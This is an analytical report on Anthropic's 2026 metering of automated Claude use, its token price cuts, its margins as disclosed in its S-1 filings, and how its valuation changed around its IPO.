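In mid-May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend metering to its flat-rate subscriptions, but only for automated use. This included programs built with the Agent SDK (a toolkit for making agents that run on Claude), scripts that call Claude Code through the `claude -p` command, automated jobs on GitHub, and third-party tools based on the SDK. From 15 June, this use would not count towards a subscriber's ordinary usage limits. Subscribers would instead get a separate monthly credit, from which Anthropic would deduct the cost of tokens at full API rates.

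The credit was $20 a month for individual Pro subscribers and $100 or $200 for Max subscribers, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. Team customers would get $20 for each Standard seat and $100 for each Premium seat. Unused credit would expire at the end of the month. Subscribers who ran out could pay API rates for more or wait for the next month's credit.

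Anthropic presented the credit as a free addition to subscriptions, but The Decoder pointed out that heavy users would pay more. A $100 subscription could cover about $1,200 worth of tokens a month, judging by Simon Willison's estimate of his own use. The credit would have covered about a twelfth of that for someone who used that much through scripts.

The rule also affected people who weren't automating anything, because it depended on which software sent the request. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its users that running Claude Code inside the editor would draw on the credit, even though running it in Anthropic's own program would not.

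Customers on usage-based Enterprise terms would have seen little change, because they already paid API rates for everything. Companies still on flat-rate Enterprise seats would have been affected, and would have received a credit that varied by seat type.

Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to take effect. *Anthropic Hits Pause on Claude Agent SDK Billing Change for Now* described the pause as probably temporary, but Anthropic hadn't revived the plan by December. Forrester's later account treats the separate credits as if they were in force, and some of its advice about costs is based on that mistake.

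Instead, Anthropic introduced a credit on 7 October that, unlike the one in the May plan, comes on top of what subscribers could already do. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, Max, Ultra and Team plans now include a monthly sum to spend on the API, and automated use under a subscription still counts towards the ordinary limits. Max subscribers get $100 and subscribers to Ultra, the top individual plan, $200. The May plan offered the same amounts to the two Max tiers.

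A Team customer gets up to $500 a month in API credit. The May plan would have given some customers much more, such as $15,000 for an organisation with 150 Premium seats, but those credits would have replaced automated use of the allowance. Enterprise customers get no monthly API credit, according to Anthropic's comparison of its plans.

### Token prices after April 2026

In May 2026, Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as the Opus models before it. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, a third less than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also cut the price of Fable, a more capable line than Opus, from $10 and $50 for version 5.1 to $8 and $40 for version 5.2.

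The largest cut was to Haiku, the cheapest model line. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for requests of up to 100,000 tokens, and at five times as much for longer ones. An agent that keeps resending its history can exceed that threshold in the middle of a job.

Cache reads matter more than these headline prices for agents, which mostly reread their own earlier work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives a price of $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, 60% less than for Opus 5. Anthropic's sample Claude Code session, with its 940,000 cached tokens, shows how much difference that makes:

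| | Input and output price | Cache read price | Same number of tokens | 30% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 and $15 | $0.30 | $0.55 | |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $0.36 |
| Opus 4.6 | $5 and $25 | $0.50 | $0.92 | |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $0.20 | $0.55 | $0.71 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $0.20 | $0.91 | $1.18 |

For the same number of tokens, the session costs 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, although input and output prices fell only 20%. About three-quarters of the saving comes from the lower price of cache reads.

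### Why a cheaper token need not mean a smaller bill

The last column of the table accounts for the extra tokens that models from Opus 4.7 onwards use for the same text. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that they use roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and older models. If everything else stayed the same, this would reduce the saving on the Opus session from 40% to about 23%.

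Token use also depends on the model, since one that reads fewer files and makes fewer mistakes needs fewer requests. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because the newer model uses fewer tokens per task. Among the customers Anthropic quotes, the file-storage company Box found that Opus 5.5 used a third of the tokens Opus 5 did, while another found that it used 20 to 25% fewer output tokens. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so others may have saved less.

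Employees can also choose a more expensive model. A developer who used Opus 4.6 in April and moved to Fable 5.2 would pay about the same for the sample session if it took the same number of tokens, and 28% more if it took 30% more tokens. Employees can also raise the bill by using fast mode, which runs Opus 5.5 up to two and a half times as quickly for twice the price. At $8 and $40, it costs well above the ordinary price of Opus 4.6.

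The company may run more tasks if each one costs less. If the cost per task fell by 40%, running about 67% more tasks would bring total spending back to its original level.

The hypothetical 200-user company described earlier went from paying $20,800 a month for flat-rate seats to $25,800 under the new billing, of which $21,800 was for usage. If all that usage had been on Opus 5 and the company moved the same work to Opus 5.5, the usage charge would fall 40%, to $13,080, by Anthropic's estimate. With seat fees, the bill would be $17,080, less than under the old flat rate. A real company was unlikely to see such a fall in 2026, because its staff were probably using Claude much more by then.

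Anthropic's revenue followed the same pattern, rising from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. According to Anthropic's amended S-1, contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes this figure and suggests that competition from cheaper models may have caused some of the decrease. Without the decrease, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

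The $600 million is about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, which looks small beside price cuts of 20% or more. New prices apply only once a model comes out, and customers may take a while to switch, so much of the quarter's use was probably still at older prices. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the extra use happened because tokens had become cheaper.

### Discounts and minimum spending

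Large customers can negotiate prices below the published rates, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes what those customers pay. The Information reported in September 2026 that the two companies were competing for enterprise spending. OpenAI aimed its public offers at small teams. When it launched the metered Codex seats, for example, it gave eligible Business customers $100 in credits for each new user, up to $500 per team.

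The $600 million is a rough upper limit on how much Anthropic's discounts grew. Even if all of it came from new discounts rather than lower list prices, discounts would have taken only about 3% more off Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter than in the second. Some customers may have won much larger reductions.

Anthropic offers lower rates in return for the multi-year minimum commitments that Kahn describes. Its plan comparison lists these incentives only for Enterprise customers who buy through the sales team.

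Such a contract can cancel out much of a price cut. Suppose a company does work that would cost $1.2 million a year at list prices. It commits to spend at least $1 million a year in return for a 10% discount, so it pays $1.08 million. Then a new model lowers the cost of the same work by 40%, to $720,000 at list prices or $648,000 with the discount. Because the company still owes its $1 million minimum, its bill falls by only 7%, and it pays $280,000 more than it would have without the contract.

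The company could avoid this by using Claude more, which may be part of the attraction for Anthropic. Anthropic also lets customers use their commitments to buy Claude-based software from its partners through a marketplace, so the company could spend some of the surplus there if it wants the software.

Customer commitments still covered a small part of Anthropic's expected business in the summer. Kahn reports that at the end of June it had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are sums in customer contracts that a company hasn't yet recorded as revenue. That was less than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) notes that when that contracted revenue is recorded depends on how much customers use. Anthropic itself had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing.

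### Reports and group budgets

Customers had complained in the spring that they couldn't see who was using Claude or for what. On 28 October 2026, TechCrunch reported on new tools from Anthropic that show companies what they get for their spending and let a group of employees share a budget.

A shared budget lets heavy users draw on what others leave unspent. Suppose ten developers each have a limit of $500 a month. Nine use $300 each, and the tenth needs $900. The tenth has to stop at $500, even though the total of $3,600 is well within the $5,000 the company was prepared to spend. With a shared budget of $5,000, all ten can finish their work. However, one person's runaway agent can use up everyone else's share.

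Anthropic also gives administrators a chart of how long spend limits block employees from working. It separates the 10% who spend the most from everyone else, forecasts the rest of the month, and shows which group or type of limit causes the most lost time. Administrators can raise the limits from the same page. This helps a company find limits that are blocking useful work, but raising them also lets Anthropic sell more tokens. The reports on what spending buys are more useful for deciding whether the work is worth the money.

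### Terms in December 2026

New Enterprise customers still get the terms Anthropic settled on in February. In November, the software company Runbear (2026) listed the seat at $20 a month, with all usage billed on top at API rates.

Smaller organisations can still avoid metering by buying the flat-rate Team plan, whose seat prices haven't changed. According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, each person has their own allowance, so a heavy user can't use a colleague's unused allowance. Team customers can use Fable only on Premium seats and for up to half their weekly limit, while Enterprise customers can use as much as they are willing to pay for.

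Anthropic is still moving companies off the old Standard and Premium seats when their contracts renew. One-year contracts signed before November 2025 have now expired, but a company that managed to renew on the old terms in early 2026 could keep its flat rate until early 2027, and one with a longer contract could keep it longer.

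## What do Anthropic's accounts show about its margins?

Anthropic's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, roughly twice what outsiders had believed in April. But gross margin excludes research, which uses most of Anthropic's computing. After paying for all its computing, Anthropic had about 45 cents of each dollar of revenue left. The new billing probably explains little of the improvement, because serving customers became much cheaper over the same period.

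### What outsiders believed

When the press reported the billing change, the usual figure for Anthropic's 2025 gross margin was about 40%, down from an earlier forecast of 50%. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Cost Surge* summarises a WebProNews article that attributed the lower forecast to rising inference costs. The same article put Anthropic's revenue at $1 billion in 2024 and about $10 billion in 2025. Those figures are close to the company's run rates at the end of each year. Parekh puts actual revenue at $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

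An article that confuses the two is a weak source for a margin figure. But the 40% is consistent with another figure circulating at the time, that inference had cost 23% more than planned. If a company plans to spend 50 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers and overspends by 23%, it spends 61.5 cents, and its margin falls from 50% to 38.5%. The overrun alone could explain the whole downgrade.

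Later estimates were higher but differed from each other. SemiAnalysis estimated that the margin had risen from 38% to more than 70%. In June, PitchBook put it at about 44% for the second quarter. Anthropic had spent 71 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second. PitchBook treated the remainder of each dollar as gross margin, which gave 29% and 44%.

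### Why 85% and 45% can both be right

The S-1 gave the actual figures in October. Kahn reports first-half revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion. That is a margin of about 85%, the same figure as in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The amended filing of 2 November added the third quarter. Based on that filing, Sacra reports computing and infrastructure expenses of $18.8 billion for the first nine months, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half.

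| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | 15% |
| **Gross profit** | **$13.9 billion** | **85%** |
| All computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| **Revenue left after all computing** | **$7.3 billion** | **45%** |

The two costs overlap, because most of the cost of revenue is presumably computing. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO* that the larger cost also covers the chips that train new models and run experiments.

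PitchBook's projection of a 44% margin for the second quarter corresponds to the lower of the two margins, which subtracts all computing costs, including research. The filing's totals imply that Anthropic spent 72 cents per dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter, including research, and PitchBook's figure was 71 cents. PitchBook had therefore counted all of Anthropic's computing and mistaken the remainder for a gross margin. Its second-quarter projection was also too pessimistic, because Anthropic spent 48 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving 52%.

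SemiAnalysis's estimate of gross margin was closer, though still too low. Its staff discussed the S-1 on 27 October. Xu's Chinese account of the discussion, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, lists a gross margin of 85% on inference, a "compute margin" of 41% and an incremental gross margin of nearly 90%, which Xu warns readers not to treat as interchangeable. The incremental margin is the share of additional revenue left after the additional cost of serving customers. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $15.1 billion and its cost of revenue by about $1.4 billion, which gives an incremental margin of 91%.

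The old 40% figure may have been right for 2025. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135% from the first half of 2025, which implies that it was about $1.02 billion in that half. Revenue was $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was only 12%. A 40% margin for the whole year would have required about 49% in the second half, which is plausible for a margin rising from 12% to 85%. People who quoted 40% in April 2026 were using the previous year's figure, and Anthropic's costs had changed a great deal by then.

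### How the computing divides between customers and research

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving Claude's customers and most of the rest went to research. The estimate is consistent with the cost of revenue, which equals 27% of the total.

The 85% gross margin depends on an estimate of how much computing went to serving customers. A company can use the same chips to answer customers in the afternoon and train a model overnight, and it has to decide how to assign the cost of idle hours. If Anthropic had assigned another $1 billion of first-half computing to customers, its gross margin would have been 79%. The 45% figure is harder to inflate because it would have stayed the same, since moving a cost between customers and research doesn't change the total.

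Free users raise a similar problem, because they bring in no revenue but still use computing power. A company could count that expense as a cost of serving customers or as a cost of finding them. Moving $500 million between the two categories would change Anthropic's first-half margin by about three percentage points. Comparing the 85% with a rival's margin is therefore fair only if both companies treat free users the same way.

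Anthropic's gross margin also depends on how it accounts for sales through other companies. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) write in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. PitchBook wrote in June that Anthropic counts everything the end customer pays as its own revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a marketplace, the marketplace keeps $20 and the tokens cost $15 to serve (invented figures). If Anthropic records the $20 as a selling expense, its gross margin is 85%. If it records the $20 as a cost of revenue, the margin is 65%. Anthropic's total cost of revenue was only 15% of sales, which left little room for the marketplaces' share, so it probably records most of that share elsewhere.

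Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That figure can't be right, because it is more than Anthropic spent on computing for all purposes. Adding the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers would bring total computing spending to $12.1 billion, and Anthropic would have earned $1.35 per dollar of computing instead of $1.82.

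The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries and stock awards, which would fit the rest of the accounts. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its total operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research leaves $4.9 billion for sales and administration, which is reasonable for a company that sells heavily through partners. If the $9.7 billion does include salaries and stock awards, at most $6.5 billion of it could have been for computing.

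### Seven quarters of revenue and computing

Anthropic defines "compute efficiency" as its revenue divided by its computing expense. The 2025 computing figures in this table are approximate because they come from growth rates and ratios that *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Parekh, Sacra and Tully, 2026) takes from the filings.

| | Revenue | Computing expense | Revenue per dollar of computing |
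|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.376 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| April–June 2025 | $0.787 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.57 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.382 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.67 |
| October–December 2025 | $2.040 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.67 to $0.69 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.731 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.555 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
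| July–September 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned in every quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue more than doubled while computing expense rose by only about an eighth. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the business to an airline that leases its aircraft in advance and pays for them whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand jumps, revenue can rise much faster than costs until the capacity runs out.

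A company can also improve this ratio by doing less research, since that cuts spending on computing without losing any current sales. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done so over the year. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, its spending on computing for purposes other than serving customers rose about fivefold, from roughly $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion, while its cost of revenue rose 2.35-fold. Anthropic could still have moved chips from research to customers for a few weeks during the busiest part of the spring, which half-yearly totals wouldn't show.

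Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, after a loss of $1.7 billion in the first. PitchBook had expected a profit of $559 million, excluding stock-based pay costs. The closest figure in the filing is an adjusted operating profit of about $2.2 billion, a margin of 19%.

In June, PitchBook also proposed a test for the third quarter, when Anthropic would start paying SpaceX the full price for the Colossus data centres after an initial discount. PitchBook would regard the second quarter's improvement as lasting if computing costs kept falling relative to revenue, and attribute it to timing if they rose. Computing costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue to 58 cents.

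The test was too simple, though, because paying more for capacity bought in a hurry can hide an improvement in how efficiently a company uses it. Anthropic's expensive short-term computing cost $5.0 billion that quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). To keep earning $2.08 per dollar of computing, Anthropic would have needed to spend $8.15 billion instead of $9.86 billion. If the short-term capacity would have cost about a third less under long contracts, a premium of around 50% accounts for the whole decline in earnings per dollar. A premium that large is possible given how sharply rental prices had risen since the winter, but the filing doesn't give a percentage.

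SpaceX's capacity may be a large part of the $5 billion. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, it costs $3.75 billion a quarter. PitchBook notes that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and SemiAnalysis's Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros counts it among Anthropic's short-term deals.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter because of expensive computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit. The adjusted margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donations, is a better measure of the pressure from computing costs. Nolan reports that it fell from 19% to 15%.

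Of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months, $94.3 billion was a non-cash accounting charge unrelated to the cost of running Claude. Investors had lent Anthropic money under notes that would later turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it would owe them became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss under accounting rules. Over the same nine months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

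Future quarters will be harder to compare with these. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases through Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic accounts for these leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. Its margins could therefore change because of how it obtains its chips, even if it runs Claude exactly as before.

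### Did flat-rate subscriptions lose money?

The accounts are also relevant to one of the most likely reasons for the billing change, which is that heavy users cost more to serve than they paid. Usage charges brought in $13.1 billion of first-half revenue, and subscriptions brought in the remaining $3.2 billion. Subscriptions include individual plans and, presumably, Team seats and the old flat-rate Enterprise seats.

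Even if the entire $2.4 billion cost of revenue had been spent on subscribers, subscriptions would have had a gross margin of about 25%. Subscribers as a group therefore paid for the computing they used, at least as Anthropic divides its computing costs. Anthropic could still have lost money on some plans and many individual users, with light users making up the difference.

The same arithmetic gives a minimum margin for metered sales. If they had accounted for all the cost, their margin would have been 82%. Serving subscribers must have cost something, so the actual margin was higher. PitchBook had guessed that the margin on high-volume API customers might be only 15 to 25%, which can't be right for metered sales as a whole. If four-fifths of revenue had earned a 25% margin, the overall gross margin could not have exceeded 40%, even if subscriptions had cost nothing to serve.

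These margins give a rough idea of when an old $200 Premium seat began to lose money. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about 88 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. If $1 of tokens at API rates also cost it 88 cents, a developer on that seat became unprofitable after using about $227 worth a month. At the early 2026 cost of 15 cents, the threshold was about $1,330. Both thresholds are probably too low. Subscribers pay less than API rates for their tokens, so Anthropic's cost per dollar of revenue is higher than its cost per dollar of tokens priced at API rates.

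By this measure, Anthropic had a much better reason to worry about its costs when it designed the new terms than when the press reported them. If the 40% figure for 2025 was right, it spent about 51 cents per dollar of revenue in the second half of the year, and a $200 seat broke even at around $395 of use. Some developers who ran Claude Code all day would have used more than that. By spring, the break-even point had risen to $1,330, which few would have reached, and the shortage of chips was a better reason to limit flat-rate use.

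### How much did the billing change contribute?

Usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. Most of the usage-based revenue probably came from customers who had always paid by the token, not from customers switched to the new billing. It includes ordinary API sales, which must also largely account for the sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although some companies buy the Enterprise plan through Amazon. If all sales through those three companies were usage-based API sales, Anthropic's direct usage-based sales could have made up at most about 39% of revenue, and Enterprise use would be only part of that.

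The five largest customers provided about a quarter of nine-month revenue, an average of $1.7 billion each. Based on Anthropic's figures for average Claude Code spending per developer, a company would need at least about 700,000 developers to spend that much on Enterprise seats. These customers are much more likely to be businesses that build Claude into their own products or resell it.

The metered share of Anthropic's revenue fell from 80% in the first half to 78% in the third quarter. If moving Enterprise contracts from flat fees to metering had been a major force, that share should have grown as more contracts came up for renewal. Subscriptions earned about $3.7 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined. Lower token prices held back metered revenue, and a boom in individual subscriptions could hide a shift among Enterprise customers. The shift may therefore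 still have been large for those customers, but it was small compared with the other changes in Anthropic's sales.

Revenue per dollar of computing doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, just after the new billing terms appeared. But most existing customers' contracts hadn't come up for renewal by March, and the doubling of Claude Code's weekly users early in the year is a much simpler explanation than the new billing.

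The size of the improvement in gross margin is even harder to attribute to billing. Gross margin depends on two averages, the revenue *p* that Anthropic receives for a million tokens and the cost *c* of serving them:

gross margin = 1 − *c*/*p*

In the first half of 2025 *c*/*p* was about 0.88, and a year later it was about 0.15. New billing terms can raise *p* by making customers pay more for the same tokens. For the hypothetical 200-user company described earlier, the bill rose 24% with no change in use. If every Anthropic customer's bill had risen that much, *c*/*p* would have fallen from 0.88 to 0.71, raising the gross margin from 12% to 29%. Even if every bill had tripled, the margin would have reached only 71%.

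In fact, most customers saw no change in their terms, and Anthropic cut the token price of its Opus models by two-thirds during this period. Customers may have offset some of that cut by moving from cheaper models to Opus. Still, *c* must have fallen a lot, and the SemiAnalysis discussion partly explains how. According to Xu, SemiAnalysis's analysts said that Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of computing had risen from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. They attributed the increase to better chips, better models, and better software for running the models.

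Even these causes are difficult to separate. About 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, according to SemiAnalysis's Jordan Nanos. A new model may raise revenue per megawatt because it is cheaper to run than the old one, because it attracts customers whose work fills chips that would otherwise have been idle, or because existing customers give it longer jobs.

The new billing could have mattered more to operating profit, which is a small difference between two large numbers. An extra $1 billion of revenue in the first half would have added about one percentage point to gross margin, but without it the operating loss would have been $1.7 billion instead of $693 million. The billing change may not have brought in that much. The 200-user company paid an extra $25 per user per month, or $75 a quarter. Anthropic would have needed 13 million such users on the new terms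 to account for its entire second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. It would have needed about 770,000 if they had all been heavy developers who each cost $420 a month more than before.

These calculations assume that people used Claude as much under metering as they would have under a flat fee. If they used it less, Anthropic gained less revenue but had more chips available for other customers during the shortage. But use per developer was growing quickly, so metering may have earned Anthropic more from each developer as the year went on.

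### Figures that would isolate the effect

Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to publish how many tokens it processes for customers and its revenue and cost per token, none of which are in the S-1. They point out that oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average selling price and average production cost. They also want to know how much of Anthropic's contracted computing capacity has arrived and is in use.

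Those figures would show how much of the higher margin came from lower serving costs per token and how much from customers paying more per token. They wouldn't isolate the effect of the billing change, because company-wide averages combine Enterprise users with API customers and individual subscribers. To measure that effect, Anthropic would need to report revenue, tokens and serving costs separately for Enterprise customers on the old and new terms, along with the number of seats that switched each quarter.

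The renewal dates would allow a fair comparison, because a company whose contract ended in March 2026 is probably much like one whose contract ended in September, apart from the month it happened to sign. As an invented example, suppose that between the first and second quarters, the companies that switched in March used 20% more tokens and paid 60% more, while those still waiting to switch used 30% more and paid 5% more. Both groups had the same new models and the same growing interest in agents, so the second group's changes are roughly what would have happened to the first group without the switch. The new terms would then have raised revenue from the first group by about 52% (1.60 divided by 1.05) and reduced its token use by about 8% (1.20 divided by 1.30).

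Anthropic must have the billing records to do this calculation. It would need to allow for customers with good negotiators, who may have kept their old terms for longer, and for companies that may have used Claude heavily just before their allowances ended. Multiplying the result by the number of customers that switched would give the revenue the new terms added. The saving would be the cost of the tokens those customers no longer used.

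## What does this imply about Anthropic's valuation?

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at about $2.2 trillion in early December. Its run-rate revenue grew by about the same factor, so higher sales alone could account for the increase. The new billing probably contributed only a small part of those sales. It has more effect on investors' risk, because usage-based revenue grows with customers' use of Claude and falls as soon as they cut back.

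### From $380 billion to $2.2 trillion

| | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| April, reported offers | Up to $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| May, funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November, share sale at $83 | About $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
| 19 November, first close | About $1.75 trillion | $81 billion | 22 |
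| 4 December | About $2.2 trillion | $81 billion | 27 |

The $81 billion comes from a November filing covered in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Sales have probably grown since, so the last multiple is likely a little too high. The April row is the least certain because it relies on press reports of investors' offers, not a completed deal. Part of each increase in valuation is also cash that investors had just put in. For example, the $965 billion includes the $65 billion Anthropic raised in that round.

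Between February and the share sale, run-rate revenue rose 5.8-fold but the valuation rose only 3.9-fold. Investors paid less per dollar of revenue, even though they had learned in October that the gross margin was about twice the figure circulating in April. The most likely reason is slower growth, since revenue that triples in three months is worth a higher multiple than revenue that grows by half.

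The sale price also valued Anthropic at less than many people had expected. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts the valuation at $1.5 trillion, against an expected $2 trillion, and the money raised at $107 billion, including a private placement. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, up 17%, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

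The price has swung widely since. It fell to $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports. On the morning of 4 December it reached a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. It recovered during the day. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* reports that the shares were roughly flat that Friday and 45% above the sale price, which is about $120.

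The recent rise in Anthropic's valuation is very weak evidence about its billing or margins. The valuation rose by more than $800 billion from the November low to 4 December, a period in which Anthropic published no new quarterly results. Pejic attributes the recovery to the company's inclusion in an MSCI share index and to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. Index funds have to buy the shares in their index, and Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. The public offering also covered only about 5% of the company, so a fairly small amount of trading sets the price for the rest.

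### The same revenue at two margins

An investor who offered $800 billion for Anthropic in April was offering about 27 times its run-rate revenue of $30 billion. At the 40% gross margin that outsiders then believed Anthropic had, that revenue would yield $12 billion of gross profit, and the offer would be about 67 times gross profit. At an 85% margin, gross profit would be $25.5 billion, and the offer would be about 31 times that. An investor who thought 67 times gross profit was reasonable could have offered $1.7 trillion for the same revenue at the higher margin.

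About 45% of revenue is left after all computing costs, including research. On $30 billion of revenue that is $13.5 billion, and the $800 billion offer is 59 times that. The right multiple depends on whether Anthropic could ever cut back on training new models without losing its customers. If it couldn't, research computing is a running cost like any other, and the April offers were nearly as expensive as they looked at the time.

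A multiple of revenue can mean little by itself. Pejic puts OpenAI's last private valuation target, already reduced, at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its run-rate revenue of about $50 billion. That multiple is close to Anthropic's in December. Yet Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter. It lost about $1.35 for each dollar of sales, while Anthropic lost three cents. Pejic doubts that OpenAI could come close to a $1.25 trillion valuation on the stock market.

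### What the new billing could have added

The sale price valued Anthropic at about 18.5 times its run-rate revenue. The valuation had risen by $1.12 trillion since February. At that multiple, the new billing would have needed to add about $6 billion a year in revenue to account for even a tenth of the increase.

That would take 20 million users on the new terms at the 200-user company's extra $25 per user per month, or 1.2 million users if they were all heavy developers. Investors might value the extra revenue somewhat above average because unchanged use costs no more to serve, but this would lower both numbers by only about 15%. Neither number is likely, because contracts switch only as they renew.

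### PitchBook's scenarios

In June, PitchBook described what would have to be true for Anthropic to be worth $965 billion. Its scenarios depend on free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on equipment.

| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Free cash flow as a share of revenue | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | 15–20% | $180–290 billion |
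| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | 30–35% | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for $965 billion | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | 30–35% | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | 40–45% | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

PitchBook assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. Anthropic's value in 2030 is then that year's free cash flow divided by 0.09 (12% minus 3%). With $130 billion of free cash flow, that value would be $1.44 trillion. To earn 12% a year over the three and a half years until then, an investor would pay about $970 billion in mid-2026, which is roughly the May valuation.

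Anthropic's filings have since tested several of PitchBook's assumptions:

| What PitchBook expected or wanted to see | What Anthropic later reported |
|---|---|
| Gross margin above 45% | 85% in the first half; about 43% over nine months if all computing counts |
| Run-rate revenue above $65 billion at the share sale | $81 billion |
| At least one profitable quarter under standard accounting rules | Operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter |
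| Revenue of $35–44 billion in 2026 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months |
| Positive free cash flow by 2029 | About $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 |

The 85% margin doesn't prove the bull scenario, because PitchBook's margin estimates counted all computing. Counting all computing, the margin was 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third, which is in or near the base scenario's range. That measure is also the fairer comparison, since free cash flow is what remains after paying for both research and serving customers.

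Anthropic's revenue was higher than PitchBook expected. After taking in $17 billion in the third quarter, the company needed only $10.8 billion in the fourth to pass the top of PitchBook's forecast range for 2026.

The free cash flow figure, from Tully, is about 21% of first-half revenue, still below the 30 to 35% in the base scenario. It was also that high partly because capital spending was only $482 million. Tully says Anthropic now plans to buy some of its own chips and equip data centres that other companies run, which takes far more capital. Free cash flow could therefore fall for a time even if margins hold.

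It is still unclear whether Anthropic meets one of PitchBook's tests, which is that less than 15% of its revenue comes from Amazon and Google. Both companies are large shareholders in Anthropic as well as customers and suppliers. Anthropic's sales through their cloud marketplaces don't show whether it meets the test, because much of that money comes from other businesses.

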